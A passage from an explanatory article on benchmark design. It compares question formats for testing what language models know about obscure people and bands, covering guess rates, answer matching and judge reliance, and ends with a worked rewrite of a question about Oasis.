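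Differences between subfields are also hard to interpret. Models recognised 44% of programming-language researchers and 18% of computer architects, although the architects had slightly more citations on average. Li suggests that programming languages attract more tutorials and course materials. Labels taken from publication venues may also lower the measured rate for architects such as Schatzberg, whose work overlaps with operating systems. Blind guessing doesn't seem to explain the ranking. "Computer security" is the best single guess, but models recognised only 28% of security researchers, a little below the overall average of about 32%.

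These biases matter much less for comparing models than for comparing researchers, because every model is asked about the same researchers. They could still favour a company whose training data includes more Chinese text, for example. A researcher's low score can mean that they are obscure, share a name with someone else, or never gave a system a memorable title, and the score alone doesn't show which.

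### Comparing question forms

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest to grade but also the easiest to guess. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, it scored 41%, where chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options added for MMLU-Pro, and they apparently differed from the right answers in ways a model could learn. Adding more options therefore doesn't necessarily make guessing harder. Because the small model was trained on such options, its scores don't measure how much ordinary models exploit these differences during a test.

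Chandak and colleagues' alternative to multiple choice, answer matching, removes the options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as a reference answer. On difficult mathematics problems, they measured how well each method agreed with a program that could verify the answers, using Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because it gave models credit for problems they couldn't solve without the options. Answer matching scored 0.97 even with a very small model as the checker. A much larger model that judged the answers without a reference scored 0.72.

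Answer matching also cost no more than multiple choice in a comparison of 17 models. Models wrote longer responses when they saw options, often solving the problem first and then going through the choices, and the added text cost more than the extra check that answer matching requires.

These results support giving the judge a reference, but they only partly apply to artifact questions. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single right answer, which removed more than half of the original questions, while an artifact question has dozens of right answers. For such cases, Chandak and colleagues suggest a list of acceptable answers, which is what an evidence record provides. They didn't test how well a judge works with such a list, or whether a model can fool the checker with vague or multiple answers.

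A question that asks for one exact value still has a single right answer, and that answer is usually hard to guess. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions of this kind, on which the leading models of the time scored below 50%. Haas and colleagues later cut the set to 1,000 questions. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of its questions asked for a date. Near the end of the process, they dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (about 12%) because the questions were ambiguous or sources disagreed about the answers, which were supposedly indisputable.

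Questions that ask for an exact value sometimes accept a range of answers. Haas and colleagues do this for many numbers because sources round them differently. For visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the judge accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. If a model knew only that the number was between one and three million, a random guess in that range would be right 11% of the time. Few facts about little-known people allow such a loose answer, but a tester should calculate the guess rate for each type of question instead of assuming that every number is hard to guess.

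The main drawback of this form is that each question tests a single fact. A model might know a painter's style, teachers and best-known works but not the day they were born. Over hundreds of questions such misses average out, so the form still works well for comparing models. SimpleQA requires neither a label nor an artifact, yet for the ten models in Li's data that had both scores, its results explained 90% of the variation in model size, compared with 99% for IKP. Ten models are too few to tell whether the question form caused the difference.

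NameRank takes the opposite approach and accepts any specific fact. Among the question forms without answer options, this one misses the least but relies most on the judge. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, the judge has to decide whether a fact is specific enough to count, and it may confirm the fact from its own knowledge.

| Question form | Guess rate | Knowledge it misses | Grading cost | Ambiguity | Reliance on a judge |
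|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 20–25% with four or five options, more if the wrong ones stand out | Very little | Low, but someone must write good wrong options | Low, because the options narrow the meaning | None |
| Free-text label | 18% for the best guess in IKP | Little | Low | High where categories overlap | Moderate |
| One exact value | Often below 1%, but higher for loose ranges | A lot about any one entity | Low | Moderate, because sources can disagree | Low |
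| Label plus artifact | Probably below 1% if conferences and large employers don't count | Known labels without an artifact, and true artifacts missing from the record | High, because each entity needs a record | High, from shared names and overlapping labels | Moderate to high |
| Any specific fact | Probably a few percent at most | Little | High, because each entity needs a reference text | Low for names, high for what counts as specific | High |

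For famous people and places, asking for a free-text label is often good enough, since models answer most of these questions correctly. Asking for one exact value is better for comparing many models with little effort. To find out whether a model has learned about someone at all, a tester can ask for any specific fact about that person.

Asking for both a label and an artifact makes most sense when the label itself is of interest and the people are obscure. Otherwise, the tester could ask only for the artifact. A guessed paper or co-author rarely matches unless the model has also guessed the right field, so requiring the field as well adds little protection against guessing and creates disputes about labels. A model that names EbbRT has shown it knows something about Schatzberg, whether it calls his field architecture or operating systems.

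### Rewriting a guessable question

The same reasoning applies outside computer science, for example to the question "What genre of music do Oasis play?" Nearly every current model can answer this, but the reasoning is the same for a little-known band. If 40% of the bands in a test play rock, a model that always answers "rock" will score 40%.

1. **Add an artifact.** The question now also asks for an album, a song or a member. If a guessed artifact matches 1% of the time when the genre is right, the guess rate falls from 40% to 0.4%.
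2. **Rule out the easy artifacts.** Many bands name an album after themselves, so the band's own name is a good guess for a title. A first name such as "Liam" is easy to guess too, as is a large home city. The question should ask for members' full names and exclude titles that contain the band's name.
3. **Identify the band.** Different bands sometimes share a name, so the question needs another detail. "Formed in 1991" gives away less about the genre than "from Manchester".
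4. **Build the record.** A full list of members and releases prevents the judge from rejecting true answers. It also increases the chance that a common song title such as "Home" or "Stay" matches by luck. The tester can refuse credit for any title that appears in the records of several bands in the test.
5. **Fix the answer format.** The model gives one artifact or writes "unknown", and the judge sees nothing else.
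6. **Measure the guess rate.** Grading the answers against the records of other rock bands shows how often an artifact matches by chance.
7. **Decide whether to keep the genre.** Critics might call Oasis rock, alternative rock or Britpop, and the judge would have to accept all three. Unless the tester wants to know about genres, the question is better without it.

The final version could read: "Name one album, song or member (full name) of the English band Oasis, formed in 1991. Do not give a title that contains the band's name. If you are not sure, write 'unknown'."

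A tester who prefers one exact value could ask Calderon and colleagues' question about where Oasis played their first gig. "The Boardwalk" is hard to guess and easy to grade, but a model could list every Oasis album and still get this wrong. The answer to their reversed question, "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", is easier to guess. The word "famous" rules out most bands, and a model that connects the Boardwalk with Manchester could answer "Oasis" without learning anything about the gig.
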